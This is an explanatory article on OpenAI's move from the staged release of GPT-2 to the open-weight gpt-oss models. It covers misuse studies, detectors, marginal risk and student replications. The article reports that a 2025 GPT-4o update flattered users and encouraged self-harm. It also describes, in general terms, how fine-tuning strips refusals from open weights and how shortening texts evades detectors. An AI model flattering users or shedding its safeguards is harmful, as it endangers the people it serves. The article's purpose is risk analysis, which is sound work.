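# OpenAI from the staged release of GPT-2 to the open-weight gpt-oss models

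## What are open weights, and what did OpenAI release in 2019 and 2025?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced a language model named GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because its staff feared that people would misuse it. Over the next nine months, it published GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version to the largest. It then kept its large language models closed until 5 August 2025, when it released two new ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download, a kind of release that a company cannot take back.

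### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes text and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or piece of a word. To write, the software repeatedly runs the model on the text so far, picks a probable next token and adds it to the text.

The model computes the estimates by arithmetic on a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Developers set these numbers by training. They start with random values and have the model predict the next token in existing text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this across the whole collection of text. Most parameters are weights in the strict sense, multipliers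 that set how strongly one intermediate result affects another, but people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably.

The finished weights are a file that is expensive to make but cheap to copy. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, or about 240 years on a single chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The resulting file is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

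Whoever holds the file can also continue training the model on a small set of new examples, which is called fine-tuning. The procedure is the same as in the original training, but it starts from the finished weights instead of random ones. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that announced GPT-2, describes fine-tuning the model on Amazon product reviews so that it would write new reviews with a chosen star rating. A July 2024 report on open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch.

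### Open weights, open source and API access

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the file containing its parameters. This alone does not make the model open source, though journalists often use that term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says that developers of open-source AI must also publish the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

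By that standard, gpt-oss has open weights but is not open source, because OpenAI did not release the training data or training code. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* says the reason was likely commercial, since a rival could use them to reverse-engineer OpenAI's technology. Outsiders can run, study and alter the models, but they cannot rebuild them or check what OpenAI left out of the training text.

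With API access, the developer keeps the weights file. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to the model on the developer's servers and receive the output. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model this way; the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. But the fine-tuning happens on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect the job and refuse it.

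The choice between an API and open weights is largely about control. Because every API request passes through its servers, a developer can check who its customers are, screen what they ask for and cut off those who abuse the service. The customers have to send it their data. Releasing the weights gives up that control, which makes people nervous but also has real benefits. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a group whose language the big companies neglect can fine-tune a model for it without asking anyone. Researchers can examine the model's inner workings, which an API hides from them.

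### Why publishing weights raises safety questions

A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model then used in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If someone had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

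Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can still take a file down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier for casual users. It does little to stop determined users, because copies remain on private machines and can be shared in other ways. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could remove it.

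Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers give current chatbots extra training to decline many harmful requests, a behaviour called refusal. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so further training can erase it. Many developers also add filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, but these are separate programs, and someone running the model on their own computer can leave them out. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

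An attacker can tamper with an open-weight model by removing its refusals, so that it will provide harmful information it already contains, or by training it on specialist material, so that it becomes better at something dangerous. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI acknowledged both possibilities and that it could do nothing about either after release. GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, and would continue any text, so it had no refusals to remove. Only the second kind of tampering was therefore a concern in 2019.

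Closed models are also vulnerable. Users get around their refusals with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, and sometimes weaken their safeguards by fine-tuning them through an API, but the developer can respond. With open weights, the developer has to build defences into the weights before release. One promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training text, so that there is less for an attacker to uncover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this resists hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. Even so, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can make tampering laborious but cannot rule it out.

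### Marginal and absolute risk

The danger of a model release depends on what it is compared with. If a hundred people each tried to write a fraudulent email that would fool a bank's customers, 38 might succeed using a search engine and existing models. With the help of a newly released model, 40 might succeed. The new model's absolute risk is all the harm people can do with it, even if they could have done the same with other tools, so it includes all 40 frauds. Its marginal risk is the harm the release adds, which is two frauds.

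Marginal risk is an appealing standard because withholding a model does little good if equally useful ones are easily available. NTIA adopted it, counting a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risks already posed by closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights already released. But NTIA also warned against concluding that an unsafe model is fine to publish because equally unsafe ones exist.

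Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds two successful frauds, the total rises from 38 to 58, even though each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem. A developer that looks only at absolute risk may instead hold back a model when doing so protects nobody.

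Either kind of risk is also hard to measure before a model's weights are published. NTIA observed that most research on what models can do uses models that are already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding weights may arrive only after publication. OpenAI tried two ways to address this problem. In 2019 it used staged release, publishing small versions of GPT-2 first and watching what people did with them. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, its staff fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's own danger threshold and added little to what existing open models could do.

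### The two releases

GPT-2 and gpt-oss belong to the same line of technology but differ greatly in scale and use. The GPT-2 figures below come from its announcement and from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the staged release. The gpt-oss figures come from the model card and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

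| | GPT-2 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | February to November 2019, in four stages | 5 August 2025, both sizes at once |
| Parameters | 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion | 20.9 billion ("20b") and 116.8 billion ("120b") |
| Training text | 40 GB, from 8 million web pages | Trillions of tokens, mostly English, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge |
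| What it does | Continues a given text | Reasons in writing, then answers; can search the web and run code; text only |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy |
| Memory needed | About 6 GB for the largest version's weights, at four bytes per parameter | 16 GB for 20b; one 80 GB graphics processor for 120b |
| Standing among OpenAI's models | Its most capable language model at the time | 20b close to o3-mini, 120b close to o4-mini, both generally behind o3 |

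Texts from early 2019 list the two smaller GPT-2 models at 117 and 345 million parameters because of a counting error that OpenAI later corrected. Hugging Face's *gpt2* page lists the MIT licence for GPT-2. Both the MIT and Apache licences let people use, change and sell what they download with very few conditions.

The gpt-oss models need surprisingly little hardware for their size because of two design choices. First, OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. At the usual 16 bits, gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes and need three 80-gigabyte processors. Second, the models are "mixtures of experts". Each layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 alternative blocks of weights, and a small routing component selects four of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters on a given token, which keeps it fast. Running the models does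 not require a large company's data centre, and a good home computer can run the smaller one.

GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs but needed a few tries to produce a good one. About half its samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. The gpt-oss models can solve competition mathematics problems. With tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9% on the 2025 AIME, a hard American contest for school students.

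In its main tests of reasoning and coding, OpenAI compared the gpt-oss models with three of its closed reasoning models, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. The 5 August announcement describes gpt-oss-120b as at "near-parity" with o4-mini on core reasoning tests, while the model card, published the same day, says it "approaches" o4-mini. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, against 80.7% for o3-mini, 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3. The model card's more modest wording fits those numbers better. The gpt-oss models were good but not OpenAI's best, and two days later the company released GPT-5 as a closed model.

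OpenAI calls gpt-oss its first open-weight *language* models since GPT-2. In between, it released other kinds of open-weight models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

### Timeline

- **14 February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the 124-million-parameter version.
- **May 2019:** OpenAI releases the 355-million-parameter version.
- **August 2019:** OpenAI releases the 774-million-parameter version.
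- **5 November 2019:** OpenAI releases the full 1.5-billion-parameter version.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI begins to offer GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI launches GPT-4 as a closed model.
- **December 2023:** Mistral AI publishes the weights of Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent.
- **July 2024:** NTIA publishes its report on open-weight models.
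- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1, a reasoning model.
- **January 2025:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that the company has been on the "wrong side of history" over open models.
- **March 2025:** Altman announces that OpenAI will release an open-weight language model.
- **June 2025:** OpenAI postpones the release.
- **July 2025:** OpenAI postpones it again, citing safety tests.
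- **5 August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

In 2019 OpenAI held back a model that could barely keep to its subject for a page. Six years later it released the weights of one that had more than seventy times as many parameters and could write working software. Altman's phrase suggests a change of heart, but Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted on the day of the launch that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of what it learned or because its situation changed. If it learned something, there should be findings, about misuse after 2019 or about gpt-oss itself, that would have justified the release regardless of competition. The decision should follow the moves of rivals and governments more closely than any test results if the change was in its situation.

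## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and what did it learn in nine months?

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs, because it predicted that people might abuse it. OpenAI listed ways they might do so but cited no case of anyone having abused a language model. Over the next nine months, its staff and outside partners studied whether readers believed the model's text, whether software could detect that text, whether extremists could adapt the model, and whether anyone was trying to misuse it.

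### The announcement of February 2019

In the post that introduced the model, OpenAI named four malicious uses:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- mass-producing abusive or faked posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money

People were already doing all four by hand. OpenAI worried that a model would make them cheaper by letting one person do the work of many paid writers. The company had already built a similar system, an Amazon review generator, which could presumably have written a thousand five-star reviews for a bad product.

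OpenAI withheld the weights of the full model, the dataset of eight million web pages and the training code. It published the smallest model, the code for generating text from it and a technical paper. Anyone with the dataset and the training code would have needed little more than computing power to rebuild GPT-2, so it made sense to withhold them along with the weights. But OpenAI still described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its earlier model, GPT. It also explained in a footnote that it had chosen pages linked by users of the forum Reddit, if the link had a score of at least three from other users, so a competent group could assemble a similar collection.

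OpenAI also cited its 2018 Charter, in which it said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". The Charter is mainly about artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and GPT-2 was not such a system. OpenAI said its decision to hold back the model might be the beginning of the concerns it had predicted, and hoped that other developers would use the decision as a case study.

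OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It therefore had two reasons for holding GPT-2 back: to prevent harm from the model and to practise for more dangerous ones. Findings about misuse could show whether the first reason was justified, but the practice might have been worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It expected its strategy to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. It promised to revisit the subject in six months but did not promise to release the larger models.

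### Four releases

In May, OpenAI updated its February post with a plan to publish the whole GPT-2 family and introduced the term "staged release". At the same time, it began sharing the two largest models privately with selected researchers.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters (as first reported) | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (117 million) | Code for generating text; technical paper |
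| May | 355 million (345 million) | Samples of text from all four models; part of the training text; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million (762 million) | Report on the release so far; template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; updated report |

The figures in brackets come from the counting error that OpenAI later corrected.

In the May update OpenAI listed what it had considered before releasing the 355-million model:

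- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much human work the process of generating text required
- how likely others were to replicate and publish such models, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, and experts' guesses about uses nobody could observe
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the review generator
- the strength of demand for beneficial uses
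- the views of experts and other interested parties

This is a sensible list, but OpenAI set no thresholds, did not say how much each item counted, and said it was still uncertain about some of them. An outsider could not have used the list to predict what the company would do next. The item on replication mattered particularly in May, when OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but believed that many groups could already train an equally capable one. A developer that reasons this way will release whatever others can build, so its timetable depends heavily on the state of the field.

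When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it wrote that it had become "generally more cautious about releasing language models" because of new research on how convincing synthetic text could be. It planned to publish the full model in a few months. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change that plan, but did not say how bad the findings would have to be.

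When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that extremists could fine-tune the model, that its output was difficult to detect, and that the field lacked standards for studying bias. Two other findings favored release. The largest model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI also cited good uses, such as code completion and grammar correction, but did not try to measure their value against the risks.

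By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field a complete test case of staged release. It was now openly giving practice as a reason for the timetable, which makes it harder to read the November date as a judgement about danger.

### Did readers believe the text?

OpenAI had four research partners. Groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection, while Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies supplied the misuse studies that OpenAI appended to its final report. OpenAI's published template contract required partners to submit any paper to it 30 days before sending the paper to a publisher and to get written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

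In the summer of 2019, the Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, founder of the advocacy group Politiwatch, had the 355-million-parameter model, then the largest one public, continue a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing, according to their account, which Al Majalla republished as *Not Your Father’s Bots*. They recruited about 500 people online and gave each one the article's two opening paragraphs, followed by either the genuine remainder or one of the three fakes. The real article seemed credible to 83% of its readers, compared with 72% for the best fake and 58% for the worst. With about 125 readers in each group, each figure has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine percentage points.

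The fake texts were not very good, even after screening. The researchers discarded those with grammatical errors, factual errors or a wandering subject, including one that drifted from Kim Jong Un to Easter cake, according to the methodological *Appendix* (2020) to their later paper. Yet one text they showed to readers quotes the chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist, and another wrongly gives DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim's father. Most readers of each text still found it credible.

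However, every reader began with real *Times* prose, which probably made what followed seem more credible. Kreps and McCain designed the experiment that way because they imagined a campaign in which a person writes the central lie and GPT-2 pads it out. Their percentages therefore measure human and machine writing together, after a human editor chose the best of the machine's attempts. When they repeated the experiment with the two larger models, the chosen texts scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article.

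For a second study, in October, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same article. A short program removed stray text such as advertisements and unfinished closing sentences. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, using a scale of 1 to 4 for each quality. Each reader's overall score was the sum of the three ratings, rescaled to run from 1 to 10.

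| Model | Mean credibility out of 10 | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | not applicable |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The gain of 0.65 was statistically significant and the gain of 0.19 was not. OpenAI wrote in November that the small final gain made it more inclined to release the full model. It was judging the full model's marginal risk compared with the 774-million-parameter model, which was already public. NTIA later adopted marginal risk as its standard.

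The argument is reasonable, but its baseline was a model that OpenAI itself had released three months earlier. The full version scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, a larger gain than the one the researchers had found significant. Small increases can add up over one developer's staged release, just as they can across releases from several developers.

The small difference may also partly reflect the size of the study. Kreps and McCain expected the gap between the two largest models to become significant with more readers. They also found that the largest model's best stories were better, with 19 of its readers giving it top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. The best stories matter more than the average to a propagandist who generates hundreds of texts and uses only a few. Nobody in the October study read a human-written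 article, so the scores don't show how close any of the models came to a journalist.

Readers' comments help explain why size made so little difference. One reader of a story from the 355-million-parameter model complained that it described two long nuclear wars between America and North Korea. Others said the story had sources, that it fitted what they thought of Donald Trump, or that they had gone with their gut. Solaiman and colleagues report that larger models improved more on accuracy than on clarity or believability, and that readers tended to explain inaccuracies away. Several readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

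People who believe a story don't necessarily change their views because of it. A year after the full release, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) reported in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* that GPT-2's articles did little to shift people's views on policy. In an experiment with stories about migrants, Republicans still supported a border wall and Democrats still opposed it, whichever story they had read. (Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, which the paper discloses.) Kreps and McCain were not very reassured by the result. In a Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they argued that propagandists often want to harden existing divisions, or to produce so much noise that people stop paying attention to the news at all. Neither study measured those effects.

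### Could extremists adapt the model?

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, each on a different set of extremist writing: manifestos by white supremacists who had carried out or attempted mass shootings, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist books and magazines, and Marxist-Leninist works by authors from Lenin to Peru's Shining Path. They prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and fed its last sentence back in three times to produce a longer text. They collected about 50 texts from each copy.

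They had no direct way to score ideology, so they measured vocabulary. One of their measures, tf-idf, picks out words that are common in one group of texts and rare in the others. A word's score is usually *f* × log(*N*/*n*), where *f* is how often the word appears in a given text, *N* is the number of texts and *n* is the number containing the word. A word found in every text scores zero, because log 1 is zero. The highest-scoring words from each copy matched the ideology of its training material, and a program that sorted the texts by topic separated them fairly cleanly.

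The copies also made mistakes. The one trained on white supremacist manifestos produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, then went back to attacking Islam. The researchers traced the mistake to a manifesto whose author had set out his opponents' arguments in order to rebut them; the model had learned the language of both sides without distinguishing his views from theirs.

This was good evidence that a small group could make GPT-2 imitate its propaganda, but not that the imitation would recruit anyone. The tests measured whether the model produced the kind of text it had been fine-tuned on, which it would also have done with cookbooks. A planned survey of how experts and ordinary readers judged the texts had not been carried out when OpenAI released the full model. The following year, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) studied OpenAI's next model in *The Radicalization Risks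 of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. Jihadists did eventually use AI for propaganda and recruitment, as MEMRI (2025) documented in research covering 2022 to 2025, but by then they had much better models to choose from.

### Could software detect the text?

If websites could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, they could remove it, and releasing the model would be less risky. OpenAI built two detectors to test how realistic this was.

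The simpler one calculates tf-idf scores for the single words and pairs of words in a document. It multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that a machine wrote the document. OpenAI tested it on text that was half real and half generated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Clark, Radford and Wu published results for two ways of generating text. At "temperature 1", the program draws each token according to the model's own probabilities. With "top-k 40", it chooses only from the 40 most likely tokens.

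| Model that wrote the text | Accuracy, temperature 1 | Accuracy, top-k 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Text from larger models was harder to detect. Detection rates fell most between 355 and 774 million parameters, where the October readers had also seen the biggest improvement. Text generated with top-k sampling is easier for software to spot because it leaves a statistical trace, with too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. But Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which human judges found top-k text the hardest kind to recognise.

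An attacker can easily make detection harder. Shortening texts to 500 characters, about a paragraph, lowered the simple detector's accuracy by about 15%. When OpenAI fine-tuned the full model on Amazon reviews, the detection rate fell from 92.7% to 70.2%, though about half of that drop was because the reviews were short.

OpenAI built its stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from real web pages. It reached about 95% accuracy on text from the largest model. Accuracy depended heavily on how the training text had been sampled. A version trained only on top-k text from the largest model was right about 99% of the time on more top-k text, but only about 50% of the time on temperature-1 text, which is no better than chance. Training on text from nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set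 of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, produced a more dependable detector that scored between 94% and 97% across all the models and sampling methods tested.

The detector's 95% success rate comes from tests in which half the documents were synthetic. On a real website the share would probably be much lower, so more of the posts it flagged would be genuine. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 posts are synthetic and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged posts, or about 16%, would be synthetic, and a moderator who deleted every flagged post would mostly be deleting the work of real people.

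In general, if a share *s* of posts is synthetic and the detector classifies both synthetic and human-written posts correctly with probability *a*, the share of flagged posts that are synthetic is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)). In the example, raising *a* to 99.9% increases this share from 16% to 91%, and raising it to 99.99% increases it to 99%. In August, OpenAI had said that a working system would probably need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%. It acknowledged that its November detector was well short of this and recommended that websites combine it with human judgement and information about accounts, such as how quickly they post and how many share an internet address.

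The Middlebury team got more promising results with GROVER, a model built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington to write and detect fake news. On a small sample of the team's extremist texts, it missed most of the machine-written ones but almost never flagged human writing. Such a detector is no use for judging single posts, but if it flags even 2% of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators have reason to look closer. By contrast, OpenAI's detector would flag about 5% of a network's posts even if people had written them all.

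### Was anyone misusing it?

To look for actual misuse, OpenAI's staff watched public websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues divide the people they were worried about into three tiers:

- **Low-skilled people with few resources**, who may act from ideology or curiosity.
- **People with moderate programming skills and resources**, who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool.
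- **Advanced persistent threats**, a security term for highly skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

Some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but OpenAI found that they showed little understanding of the technology and that the discussion had declined by May. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but had found nobody writing code to do it. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord. Others could have misused these bots, but OpenAI saw little immediate risk from them. It concluded that the two lower tiers were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

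That conclusion seems fair for that short period. The 774-million-parameter model had been public for less than three months when OpenAI released the full version. Until then, nobody outside OpenAI's partnerships could download OpenAI's own copy of the largest model, so the company could only observe what people did with weaker ones.

The monitoring was close to useless for detecting skilled groups, because state agencies do not plan their operations on public forums. Finding nothing is weak evidence of absence when monitoring was unlikely to find anything. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an amateur group is misusing GPT-2, and expects monitoring to catch such a group 80% of the time. If nothing turns up, the estimate should fall to about 17%. For an intelligence service that monitoring would catch only 5% of the time, the same 50% estimate should fall only to about 49%.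 Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not rule out work by nation states or sophisticated criminals. They also say that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering such groups, and that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

This gap may have mattered less to the decision for states than it appears, because withholding the weights would not have stopped them. Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021) quotes researchers who thought it "almost certainly possible" for governments such as China's and Russia's to train and run even GPT-3, a much more powerful model. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers.

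Skilled criminals are the harder case. A fraud gang might have good programmers and a clear use for convincing text but not want to spend money training its own language model. Free weights would probably have helped such a gang more than they helped a government or a bored forum user, and OpenAI had almost no way of knowing whether any gang was interested.

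## Was the caution over GPT-2 justified?

Many language researchers thought the caution was unjustified, and they said so within a day of the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, described academics in the field as largely hostile. They thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press attention. Howard himself was more worried. He told The Verge that such technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose and drown out everyone else.

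### The objections of 2019

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. In OpenAI's showpiece, a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model gave the animals one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. Zhang pointed out that an absurd opening also makes an absurd continuation harder to notice. He judged that a malicious person could not have used any of the published samples immediately.

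Zhang had to soften part of his argument after Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's developers, told him he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. Zhang conceded that the right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories. Readers were also more forgiving than he was. In the Cornell experiments that summer, most people believed articles with mistakes about as obvious as giving a unicorn extra horns.

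Zhang also argued that secrecy was the wrong defence. He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs, because only the deceptive ones lose most of their force once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, whereas today everyone has heard of Photoshop and society has survived it. On this view, OpenAI should have made GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible. But OpenAI could do that without publishing the weights, and more people probably learned about synthetic text from the press coverage of February 2019 than would have learned about it from the weights.

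Zhang's argument about research is harder to answer. Open code and weights let scientists build on each other's work without repeating it and check surprising results. Zhang trusted OpenAI's results but not everyone's, and feared that other laboratories would copy its secrecy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of general risks, not a rigorous assessment, and that withholding the model stopped independent researchers from doing one. It wanted academics to have the full model. OpenAI partly met this demand in May, when it began sharing the larger models with chosen partners, but its contract required them to get approval before publishing.

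The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is the hardest to settle. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that the company gave selected news outlets a limited demonstration while it kept the model from researchers. This was a good way to get headlines and to start the public discussion OpenAI had said it wanted, so it fits either motive. But a publicity stunt would not have needed nine months of follow-up studies, some of which reflected poorly on the company's own detectors. Zhang, despite his criticism, thanked OpenAI for its "deliberate thought".

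EFF also observed that powerful groups could recreate everything OpenAI was worried about. Within months, students were trying to do so.

### Two attempts to rebuild the model

In early June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) Leahy explained that Google had lent him the computing power through a programme for researchers, apparently with few questions asked. He ran the training for about a week on a cluster of chips that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He had never worked with this kind of chip or model before, and he estimated that the project took him 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800.

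Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was poor. Researchers compare language models by perplexity, which they calculate by averaging the error −log *p* over a test text and raising *e* to that average. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. With help from OpenAI, Leahy measured his model properly and published the results in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019).

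| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (passages whose last word depends on the wider context) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He blamed differences in his training set-up. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had guessed at several settings, including how the training program joined one text to the next. He thought the faults were easy to fix, but withholding the code had hindered one able amateur, at least for a few months.

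On 13 June Leahy announced in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that he would not release the model. Three OpenAI employees had spent an hour discussing the risks with him, and he had still meant to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies dangers from advanced AI, then persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy called his decision mostly symbolic. He gave up little by withholding such a weak model, though he thought a skilled person could have used it as a head start on a better one.

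Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice that August. They had no experience of language modelling either, but they had a better starting point, the published code of the fake-news model GROVER. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues changed the code to train a model on GPT-2's task but kept most of GROVER's settings.

They gathered training text from pages linked on Reddit, as OpenAI's footnote had described, and skipped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They also removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it, and kept only English text of at least 128 tokens. To remove near-duplicates, they broke each document into overlapping five-word runs and discarded documents that shared too many runs with another. They tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers about missing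 details, without success. Their model still had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the test sets.

The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google provided it free. The students published the weights partly because they argued that if two beginners could rebuild GPT-2, an overwhelming number of other people could too, so OpenAI's delay protected nobody. They also believed that defenders needed a large language model because such models were the best tools for detecting synthetic text. This second reason is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had already published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, and it later built its best detector by training a different model on such samples. Defenders did need the weights if they wanted to study fine-tuned copies of the full model.

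The first reason is mostly right about skilled groups. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But none of them had published a model of that size, and the $50,000 cost of training one is a lot for a spammer without free chips from Google. The delay worked for about six months against people who could download a model but not train one. It stopped working once anyone could download the Brown model, more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

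The students also shared their training text, OpenWebText. In 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). By then, imitating GPT-2 had become far cheaper. In May 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published code that trained the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). OpenAI never withheld that version, and the full one costs more to train, but nobody could have kept either scarce for long.

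### The case for waiting

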